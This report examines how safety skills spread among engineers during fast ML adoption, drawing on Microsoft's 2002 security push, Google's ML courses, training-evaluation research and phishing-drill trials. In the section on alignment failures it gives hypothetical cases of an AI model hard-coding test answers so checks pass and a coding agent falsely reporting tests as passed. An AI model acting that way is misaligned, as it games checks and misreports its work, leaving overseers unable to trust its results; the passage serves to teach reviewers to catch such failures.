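# How safety skills and norms spread among engineers when machine learning is adopted quickly

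## What safety competence is, and how adoption outruns it

Most companies that write software employ a few specialists in security, safety or fairness, and many more engineers who build products. The specialists cannot read everything the others produce, so whether a dangerous mistake reaches the public depends a good deal on non-specialists, the engineers who build or use machine learning (ML) systems but whose job is not safety, security or fairness. ML systems are programs that learn patterns from examples instead of following rules a person wrote. Non-specialists need some safety competence, which means being able to recognise safety problems in their own work, looking for them, and acting when they find them. Part of this competence comes from courses, and much of the rest comes from norms, the practices engineers expect of one another whether or not a rule requires them, such as asking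 a colleague to read new code before it ships.

A useful technique usually spreads faster than the courses and norms for using it safely. Microsoft faced this problem in 2002, when it stopped work on Windows to teach its programmers security. The problem came back in the late 2010s, when companies released tools for checking whether ML models treat groups of people differently. It came back again from 2025 with coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files, run commands and report back with little supervision.

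### Four places where competence fails

To catch a safety problem and act on it, an engineer needs knowledge, attention, motivation and the standing to stop work. Any one of these can be missing even when the others are present.

The first part of safety competence is knowledge. Suppose an engineer trains a model to find tumours in scans, and splits the scans at random into a training set and a test set. Many patients have several scans, so many of the patients in the test set are also in the training set, and the model scores far better on the test than it will in a hospital. The engineer has never heard of this mistake, so she will not find it by checking her work more carefully.

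Engineers also need attention, because they can overlook a flaw they understand. Her colleague could explain how attackers send commands to a database through a web form. But when he reviews a 600-line change late one afternoon, he is checking whether the new search page works, and he misses the line that would allow this attack.

Motivation fails when someone sees a problem but has no reason to pursue it. A developer on a speech-recognition team notices that the product mishears speakers with one regional accent. The fix would take two weeks and her manager counts finished features, so she leaves a comment in the code and moves on. Standing fails later, when someone tries to act on a problem but lacks the authority. A junior engineer discovers the night before a launch that the team ran its safety tests on an old version of the model. He tells everyone he can think of, but neither he nor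 any of them has the authority to delay the launch.

A rough calculation shows why this matters for training. Suppose each of the four is in place 80% of the time and they fail independently, which they surely don't in practice. Engineers then deal with about 41% of the problems they face (0.8⁴). A perfect course on how systems fail would raise knowledge to 100%, but the total only to 51%. If nobody is allowed to delay a launch, one of the four is at 0%, so the total stays at zero even with the course.

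### The arithmetic of the gap

Even a good course takes time to reach people. The table is an illustration in which the number of people using a new technique doubles every six months, courses train 500 people at the start and 500 more every six months after that, and nobody leaves or forgets what they learned.

| Months | Users | Trained so far | Trained share | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
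| 0 | 500 | 500 | 100% | 0 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 0 |
| 12 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 75% | 500 |
| 18 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 50% | 2,000 |
| 24 | 8,000 | 2,500 | 31% | 5,500 |

The training department has kept up its pace and has now taught five times as many people as it had at the start, but the number of untrained users has risen from zero to 5,500. Doubling the courses to 1,000 people per half-year would delay the decline in the trained share by only six months. The share would still fall to 50% at month 24 and 31% at month 30. Even if adoption stopped at 8,000 users, the original programme would need five and a half years to clear the backlog.

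The same growth also weakens norms. When the number of engineers using machine learning doubles every six months, half of them at any time have less than six months' experience with it. A newcomer trying to learn how careful people behave mostly sees other newcomers, and the colleague who reviews her code may have only a few months' experience.

### Google teaches its engineers machine learning

Companies rarely publish curves like these, but some figures exist for Google's turn to machine learning in the 2010s. Fortune (2015) reported that more than 100 of the company's teams were working with its machine-learning group, up from a handful a year before. In 2012 Google had two projects in deep learning, the branch of ML that uses many-layered neural networks. By September 2016 it had more than 1,000, a spokesperson said in Fortune's *Why Deep Learning Is Suddenly Changing Your Life* (2016).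 That is about nine doublings in roughly four years, or one every five or six months. These figures count projects rather than people and start from almost nothing, but the pace is close to the one in the table.

*Corporate Learning at Scale* (Asuncion, de Haan and colleagues, 2014) describes an optional ten-week machine learning course that Google ran for its engineers in late 2013. About 6,500 people from more than 80 offices registered. Each week, an in-house expert lectured on the theory, other experts showed how they had applied it to Google's products, and participants could do a programming assignment. Of those who answered the final survey, 46% planned to use machine learning as a result of the class and 6% said they already were.

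A bigger drive began in about 2016. Google Brain, the company's deep-learning research group, was running "ninja" classes for people from other departments, according to Benton Institute's *The Great AI Awakening*. ITPro Today's *Google Offers Free Machine Learning Training Course* describes how a two-day boot camp for engineers grew into the Machine Learning Crash Course. Google had delivered the course to more than 18,000 employees by March 2018, according to Rosenberg (2018) in *Machine Learning Crash Course*. A parallel announcement from Google used the word "enrolled", which is a weaker claim because people often enrol in courses they don't finish.

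The 18,000 mostly learned how to make models work. They learned to measure a model's error, reduce it step by step, and build classifiers and neural networks with Google's own software. Parts of the course dealt with mistakes Google's experts had made, and it closed with short lessons on designing real systems. But the successes that Google credited to it were better camera calibration, virtual reality for Google Earth and smoother streaming on YouTube. The public version gained a 60-minute module on fairness in October 2018, more than seven months after the course itself went public. Google's *A new course to teach people about fairness in machine learning* introduced the module, and Dice's *Google's New Machine Learning Curriculum Aims to Stop Bias Cold* (2018) covered its release.

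So a large and apparently popular training programme can widen the gap. Asuncion and colleagues said they would measure their programme's success by how much Google's products came to use machine learning. Such a course adds people to the table's column of users, but whether it also adds people to the column of those who know how the technique fails depends on what it teaches.

### Four ways to judge a course

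Professional trainers have a standard vocabulary for asking whether a course worked. Donald Kirkpatrick set it out in 1959 and 1960, and Kirkpatrick Partners' *The New World Kirkpatrick Model* (2024) defines the four levels much as follows:

- Reaction: how far participants find the training agreeable, engaging and relevant to their jobs.
- Learning: how far they come away with the intended knowledge, skills, attitude, confidence and commitment.
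- Behaviour: how far they apply what they learned once they are back at work.
- Results: how far the outcomes that the organisation wanted actually follow.

For a security course, a feedback form measures reaction and a quiz measures learning. Measuring behaviour requires looking at the code participants write months later. Results would be fewer vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker can exploit) in shipped products. Companies most readily quote the completion rate, which does not measure even reaction, the first level, because it records only how many people finished the course.

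Measures of training that are easy to collect only weakly predict those that are harder to collect. *A Meta-Analysis of the Relations Among Training Criteria* (Alliger, Tannenbaum and colleagues, 1998) pooled 34 studies and reported correlations, where 0 means no relationship between two measures and 1 means a perfect one. How much people liked a course correlated at .02 with what they knew straight after it. Their test scores straight after the course correlated at .11 with their later behavior on the job, accounting for about 1% of the differences in that behavior. Asking trainees to demonstrate the skill predicted job behavior somewhat better, at .18. To the researchers' surprise, so did asking them whether the course would be useful in their work.

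They suggest this is because trainees know what conditions they will return to at work. A test measures what someone has learned, but not whether their job will let them use it. The junior engineer on the eve of the launch, for example, would have passed such a test.

These correlations compare trainees with one another, so a course that improved everybody's behaviour by the same amount could show no correlation at all. The low figures are a reason to distrust quiz scores as a stand-in for behaviour, but they are not evidence that courses fail. To find out whether a course changes anything, researchers need to compare the trained with a control group of people who get no training. Alliger and colleagues found only two studies that related test scores to results. The correlation there was fairly high, at .52, but two studies are too few to rely on.

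Few organisations checked whether training changed what people did at work. The same source cites industry figures from the mid-1990s showing that companies collected reactions for over 90% of courses, tested learning in about a third, checked behaviour in about a tenth and tracked results in almost none. Google's 2013 course was better placed than most to measure behaviour, because the company keeps most of its code in one repository. The course's designers planned to search it for signs that former students were using machine learning, although this would not measure how carefully they used it.

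### Better eyes or more suspicion

One way to measure behaviour is to give engineers a mixture of sound and flawed work and record what they flag. The catch rate is the share of real problems that a person or team notices, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound work that they wrongly flag. The catch rate means little without the false alarm rate, because anyone can reach a catch rate of 100% by flagging everything.

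Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics for decisions under uncertainty, combines them into a measure of discrimination: how well someone tells bad work from good, as distinct from how readily they raise an alarm. The formula is

$$d' = z(\text{catch rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

where z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, 16% about −1). A d' of 0 means that the person is guessing. A companion measure, the criterion, is minus half the sum of the same two z values, and it falls as people grow more suspicious. Safety researchers in construction use d' for telling hazardous scenes from safe ones, as in *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people who check AI-assisted work for errors.

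In a hypothetical example, a team reviews 1,000 changes to a program, 100 of which are flawed. Before a course, it catches 60% of the flawed changes and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. After the course, it catches 80% of the flawed changes but wrongly flags 25% of the sound ones. The last column shows what a real improvement would have looked like.

| | Before | After | A real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
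| Catch rate | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| d' | 1.53 | 1.52 | 2.12 |
| Criterion | 0.51 | −0.08 | 0.22 |
| Flaws caught | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| False alarms | 90 | 225 | 90 |

A company that reported only the catch rate would say, correctly, that its engineers now find a third more flaws. But the engineers have only become more suspicious. Their ability to tell good from bad, measured by d', has stayed at about 1.5.

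Overall accuracy does not settle the matter either, because it depends on how many of the items are flawed. On these 1,000 changes, the team's share of correct verdicts drops from 87% to 75.5%. If the examiner had made half of the test items flawed, as is tempting when flaws are rare, the same two rates would show accuracy rising from 75% to 77.5%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) argues that a judge's accuracy can change because the judge has become better at spotting flaws or just more suspicious, and that the two call for opposite remedies. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) similarly criticizes research on people who work with AI advice, which tends to report accuracy and reliance but miss changes in how much evidence people demand.

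More suspicion can still be worth having. The team caught 20 more flaws at the price of 135 more false alarms, so the change pays if a missed flaw costs more than about seven times as much as a false alarm. For a hole in a payment system it probably does; for a misaligned button it doesn't. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the general rule. A reviewer does best to flag a piece of work when what she sees is at least β* times as likely to come from flawed work as from sound work, where

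$$\beta^* = \frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{flawed})} \times \frac{\text{what is at stake in judging sound work rightly}}{\text{what is at stake in judging flawed work rightly}}$$

The threshold for flagging a flaw is higher when such flaws are rare and lower when they are serious. The same paper extends this idea to stopping work, and counts it as a false alarm when an engineer halts work that breaks no written rule. The engineer should instead have taken the matter to whoever has the authority to decide.

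If a small test has five planted flaws and someone finds all five, the catch rate is 100% and d' is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number caught and 1 to the number planted, which turns five out of five into 92%, but a score based on five flaws is still rough.

### Alignment failures beside security flaws and unfair models

An alignment failure occurs when an AI system pursues something other than what its developer or user asked for or meant. For example, a programmer might ask a model to repair a function that calculates delivery dates and has three automatic tests. The model writes code that recognises the three test inputs and returns the expected answers, so every test passes but the function is still broken. Or a coding agent might change a program without running the tests, then report that they all passed. This is a false success report, a statement that work is finished,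 tested or correct when the record does not support it.

Like a security flaw or an unfair model, such a failure can exist in a product that looks finished. The product works in a demonstration, and the harm comes later, often to someone who had no part in the work. In all three cases, the engineer has to look for problems that ordinary use will not reveal.

Reviewers have to look for security vulnerabilities and unfairness in different ways. A reviewer looking for a vulnerability has to imagine an attacker, but once someone has broken in, there is little dispute that the vulnerability exists. Unfairness may be invisible in any single decision. Xu and Doshi (2019), in *Fairness Indicators*, give the example of a moderation system that keeps marking harmless comments from certain groups as spam or as highly toxic. One such mark looks like an ordinary mistake, and the pattern is visible only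 when the marks are counted by group. People may also disagree about what a fair outcome would be. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) asks whether the person who oversees a hiring system must accept its provider's idea of fairness, and finds no stable right answer to check decisions against. Without such an answer, nobody can calculate what share of unfair decisions the overseer catches.

The delivery-date function and the unrun tests are easier in that respect, because an engineer can catch the first by trying a fourth date and the second by reading the log of commands. Other cases depend on what the user meant. If someone asks an agent to speed up a web page and it deletes a feature few people use, it has arguably done as it was told. The source of the evidence is a harder difference to deal with. An engineer who checks for a vulnerability or a biased model can usually trust the test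 results on her screen. With a coding agent, the system that did the work may also have written the tests, the summary and the explanation of any oddities, and a busy reviewer reads those first.

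## Microsoft stops Windows development to teach security, 2002

In 2001 the worms Code Red and Nimda (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) spread through Microsoft's products. Code Red infected more than 200,000 Windows PCs in two weeks, according to Neowin's *Microsoft briefly stopped Windows development in February 2002 to focus on security*. Some customers began to reconsider running the company's web server, Internet Information Services (IIS).

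Microsoft already had a small group of specialists, the Secure Windows Initiative, who went from team to team helping programmers find flaws in their features. Michael Howard, a member of the group, recalled in a Microsoft retrospective 20 years later that this worked well but "simply wasn't scalable". Teams kept asking the same questions, so he and a colleague, David LeBlanc, put the answers in a book. Late in 2001 the specialists expanded their work to a larger effort with the people building .NET, Microsoft's new platform for writing and running programs. Between one and two thousand of them stopped adding features, took security training and looked for flaws until they thought the product was safe enough to ship. In January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, told all employees by email that anyone who had to choose between adding a feature and fixing a security problem should choose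 security.

### A week of classes and two months of review

Windows was a bigger job, with close to nine thousand people and a great deal of old code. In an interview that September with David Stevenson of CODE Magazine, Steve Lipner, Microsoft's director of security assurance, said that about four people had trained everyone who contributed to Windows, roughly 8,500 people, in the last week of January. They filled a hall of about 950 seats ten times, with specialised courses for developers, testers and program managers (the people who plan what a feature should do).

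On 1 February 2002, everybody working on Windows stopped their ordinary work. Cherry (2002), in *Security Coding Halt, New Hires*, reported a one-month suspension, but it lasted until the end of March.

The teams began with threat modelling, which means working out how someone might attack a program before looking for the flaws that would let them. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes how a team lists what its component has to protect and the routes by which anyone can reach it, works out what harm an attacker could do, estimates how likely that is, and chooses a countermeasure. For a component that shares folders over a network, the files need protecting and the route is the network connection. One threat is that a stranger overwrites the files, and one countermeasure is to make every newly shared folder read-only until its owner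 changes the setting. Microsoft adopted that countermeasure in the next big update of Windows XP, as Lipner discovered when he got an "Access Denied" message while trying to copy his own data to a shared folder.

Teams also used the threat models to decide which code to review first, based on how exposed it was and how much damage a flaw could do. Some of the highest-priority code was in sample programs that did not run as part of Windows. Microsoft supplied them for outside developers to learn from, and Lipner's group knew that customers would paste them, along with any flaws, into their own products with as few changes as possible.

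Code review and attack testing followed. Old code needed the most attention because, as Howard later explained in Microsoft's *Trustworthy Computing*, programmers had written it with earlier threats in mind, when most of them knew little or nothing about security. He wrote that the purpose of a security push was to get teams to review this code by hand. For every file in Windows, a developer had to sign off in a database that she had checked it against a set of criteria. This made one person answerable for each file, but the sign-off couldn't show how carefully she had read it.

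The class was a tiny part of the effort. At half a day each, 8,500 people spent about 200 person-months in class, while two months of review by the same people comes to about 17,000 person-months, roughly 85 times as much. Microsoft's *When It Comes to Protection from Vulnerabilities, Process Trumps "Many Eyes"* gives a cost of more than $200 million for training more than 13,000 Windows employees, which led to a line-by-line review of Windows Server 2003, the server version then in development. (The higher headcount may include people who took the class after January 2002.) That is about $15,000 per person, far too much for a half-day class, so most of the money presumably paid for the engineers' time on the review.

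Lipner and Howard similarly observed that when a whole team took the class just before a push, people learned from doing the push as well as from the class. They had just heard what flaws look like, and then spent eight weeks looking for them alongside their colleagues. Of the four things an engineer needs to catch a problem and act on it, the class supplied only knowledge. The halt gave people time to pay attention, and the sign-off gave them a reason to. Gates's email gave some standing to anyone who wanted to delay a product. Howard told Network World that Microsoft had delayed Windows Server 2003 by nine months over security.

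Between March and July 2002, the teams behind Office, SQL Server (a database), Exchange (an email server) and other products each stopped work in turn for one to two months.

### The push becomes a routine

Microsoft held the push late in the development of Windows Server 2003 only because the product was nearly finished when the company decided to hold one. Teams had two months to do work that Lipner and Howard thought should be spread throughout development. The specialists therefore made this work a permanent procedure, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), which Microsoft launched in July 2004, according to its *A Decade of SDL*. The SDL applied to any software that would handle personal information, connect to a network or be used by organisations. Howard said this covered about 90% of products, as Naraine reported in *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* (2005).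 Games for very young children were exempt.

Under the SDL, engineers took a security refresher every year because attacks change. Integer overflows, in which a number grows too large for the space a program has set aside for it, had become a far more important flaw within four years, so even an engineer who was fully competent in 2001 needed an update. Howard told Naraine that the company tracked attendance up to the vice presidents.

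Each product team also got a security adviser, known inside Microsoft as a "security buddy". The adviser joined during planning, commented on the plans, explained what the team would have to show before release and stayed until the product shipped. Advisers helped with problems but left the teams to solve them. The advisers came from a central security team that Microsoft kept small so that responsibility would stay with the people writing the code. The central team also wrote the rules, taught the courses and investigated flaws that outsiders reported.

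Microsoft devised measures for the product teams too, ranging from the share of staff trained to the rate at which people found flaws after release, and planned to report the totals to its executives. Lipner and Howard called the measures proxies because a program's security is very hard to measure directly.

Two to six months before a team finished its product, the central team carried out a Final Security Review. The product team filled in a questionnaire and had an interview. The reviewers rechecked bugs that the product team had first filed as security problems and later decided were harmless, and for a major release they also tried to break into the software. If they found a pattern of flaws, the product team was supposed to fix them and also return to the stage of work that had let them through, which might mean improving the training.

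The central team thought threat modelling was the most valuable part of the SDL, but Lipner and Howard labelled this as opinion and anecdote. Lipner's *Lessons Learned About Building Secure Software* (2019) credits the SDL's success largely to a security team that set out to help developers rather than measure their compliance, and to developers who accepted that security mattered. He may be right that this norm explains much of the success, but he helped to build the programme, and Microsoft was also measuring compliance.

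### Fewer security bulletins

Naraine reported the figures that the press used, 62 security bulletins for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003. A bulletin is a public notice in which Microsoft describes one or more flaws and supplies a fix. Naraine did not say what period the figures covered or how serious the flaws were. He was reporting on Lipner and Howard's paper, which charts the "critical" and "important" bulletins, the top two of four severity grades, for the year after each release.

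The figures of 62 and 24 probably cover more than a year or include milder flaws. On a Microsoft blog in 2004, Howard counted 40 critical or important bulletins for the old system and 9 for the new one in the first 320 days. To reach 62 and 24 within a year, Microsoft would have had to issue 22 more such bulletins for the old system and 15 more for the new one in the remaining 45 days. Howard's figures are safer to quote because he gives both the period and the severity. He also gave figures for SQL Server and Exchange, whose teams put the results of their pushes into a service pack, a bundle of fixes for a product already on sale.

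| Product | What Howard compared | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 Server and Windows Server 2003 | First 320 days on the market, critical or important bulletins | 40 | 9 |
| SQL Server 2000 | 15 months on either side of Service Pack 3 | 13 | 3 |
| Exchange 2000 Server | 21 months on either side of Service Pack 3 | 7 | 1 |

Each count fell by more than three quarters. IIS 6, the new version of the web server that had worried customers in 2001, had no bulletins in nearly a year and only one in its first two years.

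These numbers are small, and Microsoft did the grading. It had no "important" grade in the Windows 2000 era, so its staff later regraded the old bulletins, knowing which product each one belonged to. Howard insisted in Microsoft's *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) that they had applied the same rules to both products. Bulletin counts also depend on how hard outsiders look for flaws. SQL Server and Exchange had been on sale for some time before their service packs, so outsiders may already have found the easier flaws. If so, the counts would have dropped somewhat even without a security push.

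The security researcher Dan Kaminsky produced a comparison without that weakness, using fuzz testing, which feeds a program large numbers of malformed inputs to see what breaks. According to Lipner in *A Decade of SDL*, Kaminsky found 126 exploitable vulnerabilities in Office 2003 and only seven potential ones in Office 2010. But the Office team had halted development for its own security training in 2002, so the people who produced the version with 126 vulnerabilities had already been trained. The drop to seven came after Microsoft had made fuzz testing a regular part of its own work.

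None of these figures can isolate what the training did, because Microsoft changed so much else at the same time. It built Windows Server 2003 with a compiler option that guards against buffer overruns, a common flaw in which input spills past the memory reserved for it and can let an attacker run his own code. With the option on, an attempt to exploit the flaw will usually cause an error instead. This protects the code of a programmer who slept through the class. (Google later went further, with libraries that prevent some flaws altogether.)

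Microsoft also switched off features that most customers did not need. A flaw in such a feature endangers fewer people, so it may get a lower grade and drop out of the count, even though the programmer made the same mistake. The single IIS 6 bulletin concerned a component that was off unless a customer installed it. In an interview quoted in Microsoft's *Q&A* (2010), Lipner described the gain as a combination of better code and remaining flaws that were harder to exploit.

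There was also no control group, unlike in later trials of security courses, because everyone who worked on Windows took the class. For a few months in 2002, however, some teams working on other products had been through a security push while others were still waiting, and someone could have compared the flaws in the code they wrote during that time. Lipner and Howard report no such comparison. They thought it "premature" to make conclusive claims about the SDL and warned that their samples were small and their periods short, although the same paper ends by calling the process effective. The figures are fairly good evidence for the whole package, but hardly any evidence for the half-day class by itself.

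### The same instruction, 22 years later

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary. They used a stolen signing key, a secret that Microsoft's systems use to confirm who a user is. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board investigated, and its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) called the break-in preventable and Microsoft's security culture "inadequate", and quoted Gates's 2002 email.

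The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021. Staff used to replace such keys by hand, but the company stopped this in 2021 after a large outage. It had no automated way to replace them ready, and no alert for ageing keys. A separate flaw let the key, which was meant for consumer accounts, also open business and government accounts. The State Department discovered the intrusion, which Microsoft had not noticed, through an alert it had built on logs available only to customers who paid extra.

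A file-by-file code review might have found the flaw that let a consumer key open government mailboxes, but it would not have retired an old key. Microsoft had designed the SDL for products that customers installed and ran themselves, and by 2023 it was running the service itself. More training might not have helped much either, because the engineers who managed the keys presumably knew that keys need replacing, and the board mostly blamed decisions that put other things ahead of security. The board advised Microsoft's leaders to consider holding back new features until security had improved substantially, which is close to what the company did in 2002.

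In May 2024 the chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to "Do security" when it conflicted with another priority, much as Gates had. The Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide programme begun in late 2023, supported this instruction. Every employee now has a security goal that counts in performance reviews, and 50,000 have taken part in an internal security academy, according to Computer Weekly's *Secure Future Initiative reveals Microsoft staff focus*.

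By November 2025, 95% of Microsoft employees had completed a course on AI-powered attacks, and engineers' attitudes to security had improved by nine points since early 2024, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025). In July 2026, *Securing our future* (2026) reported that more than 99% of full-time staff had finished their mandatory training. Of these figures, only the nine-point improvement fits any of Kirkpatrick's four levels of training evaluation, and it is at best evidence of learning, the second level.

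The technical figures are more informative. By July 2026, sign-in that resists fake login pages covered 99.97% of user-device pairs. Default settings also kept 83% of the automated systems that build Microsoft's software from fetching components from unapproved sources. Like the compiler option of 2002, these protections work regardless of what engineers learned in a course.

The initiative is still far from complete. In April 2025 Microsoft reported that five of its 28 engineering objectives were nearing completion and 11 had made significant progress. Claims Journal (2025) repeated those figures that July, after hackers had exploited vulnerabilities in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, and Senator Ron Wyden had accused the company of negligence. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives that had reached their target, three that were nearing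 completion and 12 that had made significant progress.

Uren (2026), in *Microsoft Forgoes Its Secure Future*, doubts that Microsoft will keep putting security first. He argues that it did so only under government pressure, which ended when the Trump administration disbanded the review board. In February 2026 Nadella replaced the head of security, and his announcement focused on selling security products. One staff announcement is weak evidence of a change in priorities, and the July 2026 report shows the engineering work continuing. But in 2002, too, Gates's email followed outside pressure, from the worms and worried customers.

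## Security courses and phishing drills put to the test

Microsoft taught everyone who worked on Windows, so it had no untrained engineers to compare them with. Most employers have many untrained engineers. In *Training Developers to Code Securely*, Ryan, Roedig and Stol (2024) asked 962 people who regularly write code whether their workplace had ever offered them training in software security or privacy. Only 39.6% said yes, 51.5% said no, and the rest said the question did not apply.

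Some of those who said yes meant a lesson on fake emails or privacy law. Only 220 people, 22.9% of the sample, described training in writing secure code. Another 75 left the description blank, so the true figure could be as high as 31%. The researchers recruited through social media and a conference talk, and developers who care about security may have been more likely to answer. *Secure coding for web applications* (2025) cites a similar figure from the Open Source Security Foundation, which found that 53% of developers had never had any training in secure coding.

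In 35 cases the training seemed to be continuous, and in 31 it happened once a year or only once. One developer had to read and sign a document about how seriously the company took security. At least five people missed their training, one of them because of project pressures. Developers wrote most favorably about courses relevant to their own work.

### What studies of coding courses measured

Ryan and colleagues also searched the research literature for evidence that courses lead to more secure code, and found no study with this as its main question. So as of 2024, it seems nobody had published a trial that gave a course to a random half of a company's developers and then counted the vulnerabilities in what the developers shipped. The existing evidence consists of side findings, most of them about what developers say or know.

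Developers at Dropbox who took part in an internal hacking contest became less overconfident, aware of more kinds of flaw and more at ease with the security team. These changes in attitude may or may not lead to safer code. Studies of games that teach secure coding, including the CyberSecurity Challenges of Gasiba and colleagues, have had mixed results. In *Towards Personalizing Secure Programming Education with LLM-Injected Vulnerabilities* (2026), researchers randomly assigned students to see a flaw either in their own project or in a textbook example. Random assignment made the comparison between the two lessons fair, but the students then filled in a survey, so the study doesn't show whether they wrote safer code afterwards.

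A few researchers did look at code. Oliveira and colleagues asked developers to modify and comment on vulnerable snippets, and wrote that having taken security classes was "highly correlated" with scoring well. But their table gives a correlation of −.313, which would mean that people who had taken classes did slightly worse. Ryan and colleagues could not work out whether the text or the table was right. In the experiment described in *Unintentional Security Flaws in Code* (2024), junior developers repaired five flawed samples using either a new tool that explained flaws or an older tool, then rewrote ten earlier functions without it. Those who had used the new tool improved more on every task. This is evidence of learning, but it comes from a laboratory exercise with a tool, whereas a security course has to affect code written months later.

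The most disputed result comes from Build It, Break It, Fix It, a contest in which teams wrote programs to a specification and then attacked one another's. Some contestants had taken a related online security course. The original 2016 paper reported a fairly large effect of the course, with a p-value of .086. If the course made no difference, a gap at least that large would still turn up about 9% of the time, and researchers usually want less than 5%. In 2020 a second paper on the same data reported no statistically significant effect. A third, also on the same data, concluded that training probably had "at most, a small impact". A literature review then cited the third paper and called for research into "why education is not working".

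Ryan and colleagues rightly object that a lack of statistical significance at the 5% level is not evidence that a course does nothing, and that some of the comparison group may have taken security classes elsewhere. But the result is not good evidence for the course either, because contestants chose whether to take it, and people who sign up for a security course may write more careful code anyway.

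Researchers who observed companies from the inside were also cautious. Poller and colleagues followed a team after a one-off security consultancy and training event, and found that its security efforts faded because nothing in the organisation sustained them. In another company, Tuladhar and colleagues found that developers struggled at first to apply a formal course to their daily work, but their practice improved as they began discussing security every day.

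### One company's bug reports

The closest thing to field evidence is a master's thesis from Tallinn, *OWASP Secure Coding Practices Checklist and Training* (Šmarjov, 2020), which studied a technology company with about 300 software engineers. The company ran a bug bounty, paying outside hackers to report vulnerabilities in its web application. In 2017 it began a training exercise in which teams defend a small network against attacks. In 2018 it added a checklist of 202 requirements for teams to go through before handing over a finished project. The checklist came from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice.

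Šmarjov studied 78 projects finished by the end of 2019 and traced the hackers' valid reports to the projects that had introduced the flaws.

| | Projects | With a reported flaw | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist filled in | 45 | 10 | 22% |
| No checklist | 33 | 15 | 45% |
| Project lead had taken the exercise | 50 | 12 | 24% |
| Project lead had not | 28 | 13 | 46% |

On this measure the checklist and the exercise look equally good. But among the 25 projects that had flaws, those with a checklist had less severe flaws and cost the company less in bounties. Having a trained lead made no significant difference to severity or bounty costs.

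The company did not assign the checklist or the exercise at random, and the teams that worked through 202 requirements may already have been more careful. Hackers also had more than a year to attack a project from the summer of 2018, but only days to attack one from December 2019. The leads of later projects had had more chances to take the exercise, so their work may look safer partly because it was newer. The sample has only 78 projects, and with a common correction for small samples, both differences in the table narrowly miss significance at the 5% level (p is about .054 for the checklist and .075 for the exercise).

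If the checklist really did more than the exercise, the most likely reason is that engineers use it while they are still working on the project, whereas they may not need what the exercise taught them until months later. Šmarjov had predicted this before he began, reasoning that even a generic checklist is a periodic reminder to think about security.

A company could settle the question by randomly choosing which teams take a course first, but it would need many teams. Suppose that 45% of projects by untrained teams later prove to have a flaw, and that the course cuts this to 35%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the company would need about 370 projects with training and 370 without, more than nine times as many as Šmarjov had. This may be one reason nobody has run the trial.

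### The trial at UC San Diego Health

Phishing is far easier to study. A phishing email imitates a trusted sender to get someone to click a harmful link or type in a password. A company can send a harmless imitation to thousands of employees and count the clicks. Many companies already run such drills and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed eight months of phishing drills in 2023 at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. The 19,789 employees were doctors, nurses and office staff, not engineers. The hospital randomly divided them into five groups of about 3,950 and sent everyone one fake email a month. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. In the other four groups, people who clicked got a lesson. It was either a page of advice or a set of questions,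 and it covered either phishing in general or the email that had just fooled them. The hospital used ten different emails and varied their order.

The lessons helped a little. On average, people in the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than those in the control group. After adjusting for the lure, the month and each person's earlier failures, the researchers estimated that the trained groups had 9.5% lower odds of clicking. With groups this large, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small compared with the differences between lures, six of which appear here.

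| What the email was about | Control group | The four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Resetting an Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5% to 2.4% |
| A problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
| Enrolment for benefits | 9.0% | 6.7% to 7.0% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3% to 9.3% |
| A traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4% to 20.1% |
| A new vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |

If the hospital had trained everyone, sent the vacation email in the first month and sent the password email last, clicking would have fallen from about 31% to under 2%, and the security department could have reported that training cut failures by 94%. Reversing the two emails would have made it appear that training made people 17 times as likely to click. Only the comparison with the control group, which received the same emails in the same months, shows that the lessons had little effect on clicking.

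Companies that sell phishing training claim that it works. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) point out in *Phishing in Organizations* that the industry report making this claim does not describe a controlled experiment.

Comparing people who have had the lesson with people who haven't can also make the lesson look more harmful than it is, because only those who click receive it. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) studied 17 drills that a large university ran for 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked in one drill, and so saw the lesson, clicked in the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for people who had not clicked. Much of this gap existed before the lesson, because some people are more prone to click, out of habit or because of pressure at work. The researchers estimate that clicking and seeing the lesson raised the chance of clicking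 next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points.

The hospital's staff also had to take an online security course every year, much of it about tricks like these. The personnel system assigned it to each employee on a different date, so in any month some people had just finished the course and others were overdue. Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently people had taken it and how often they clicked. The comparison was not randomised, and no group was exempt from the course. Still, if the course protected people for even a few months, those who had just taken it should have clicked less often than those who had last taken it more than a year before.

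### How few people a drill teaches

In a typical month, about 10% of employees clicked the link in a phishing drill, and people finished only 24% of the lessons that then appeared on their screens. So of every 1,000 people sent a drill, about 24 finished a lesson. Over the eight months, the nearly 16,000 people in the four trained groups triggered 15,332 lessons and finished roughly 3,700.

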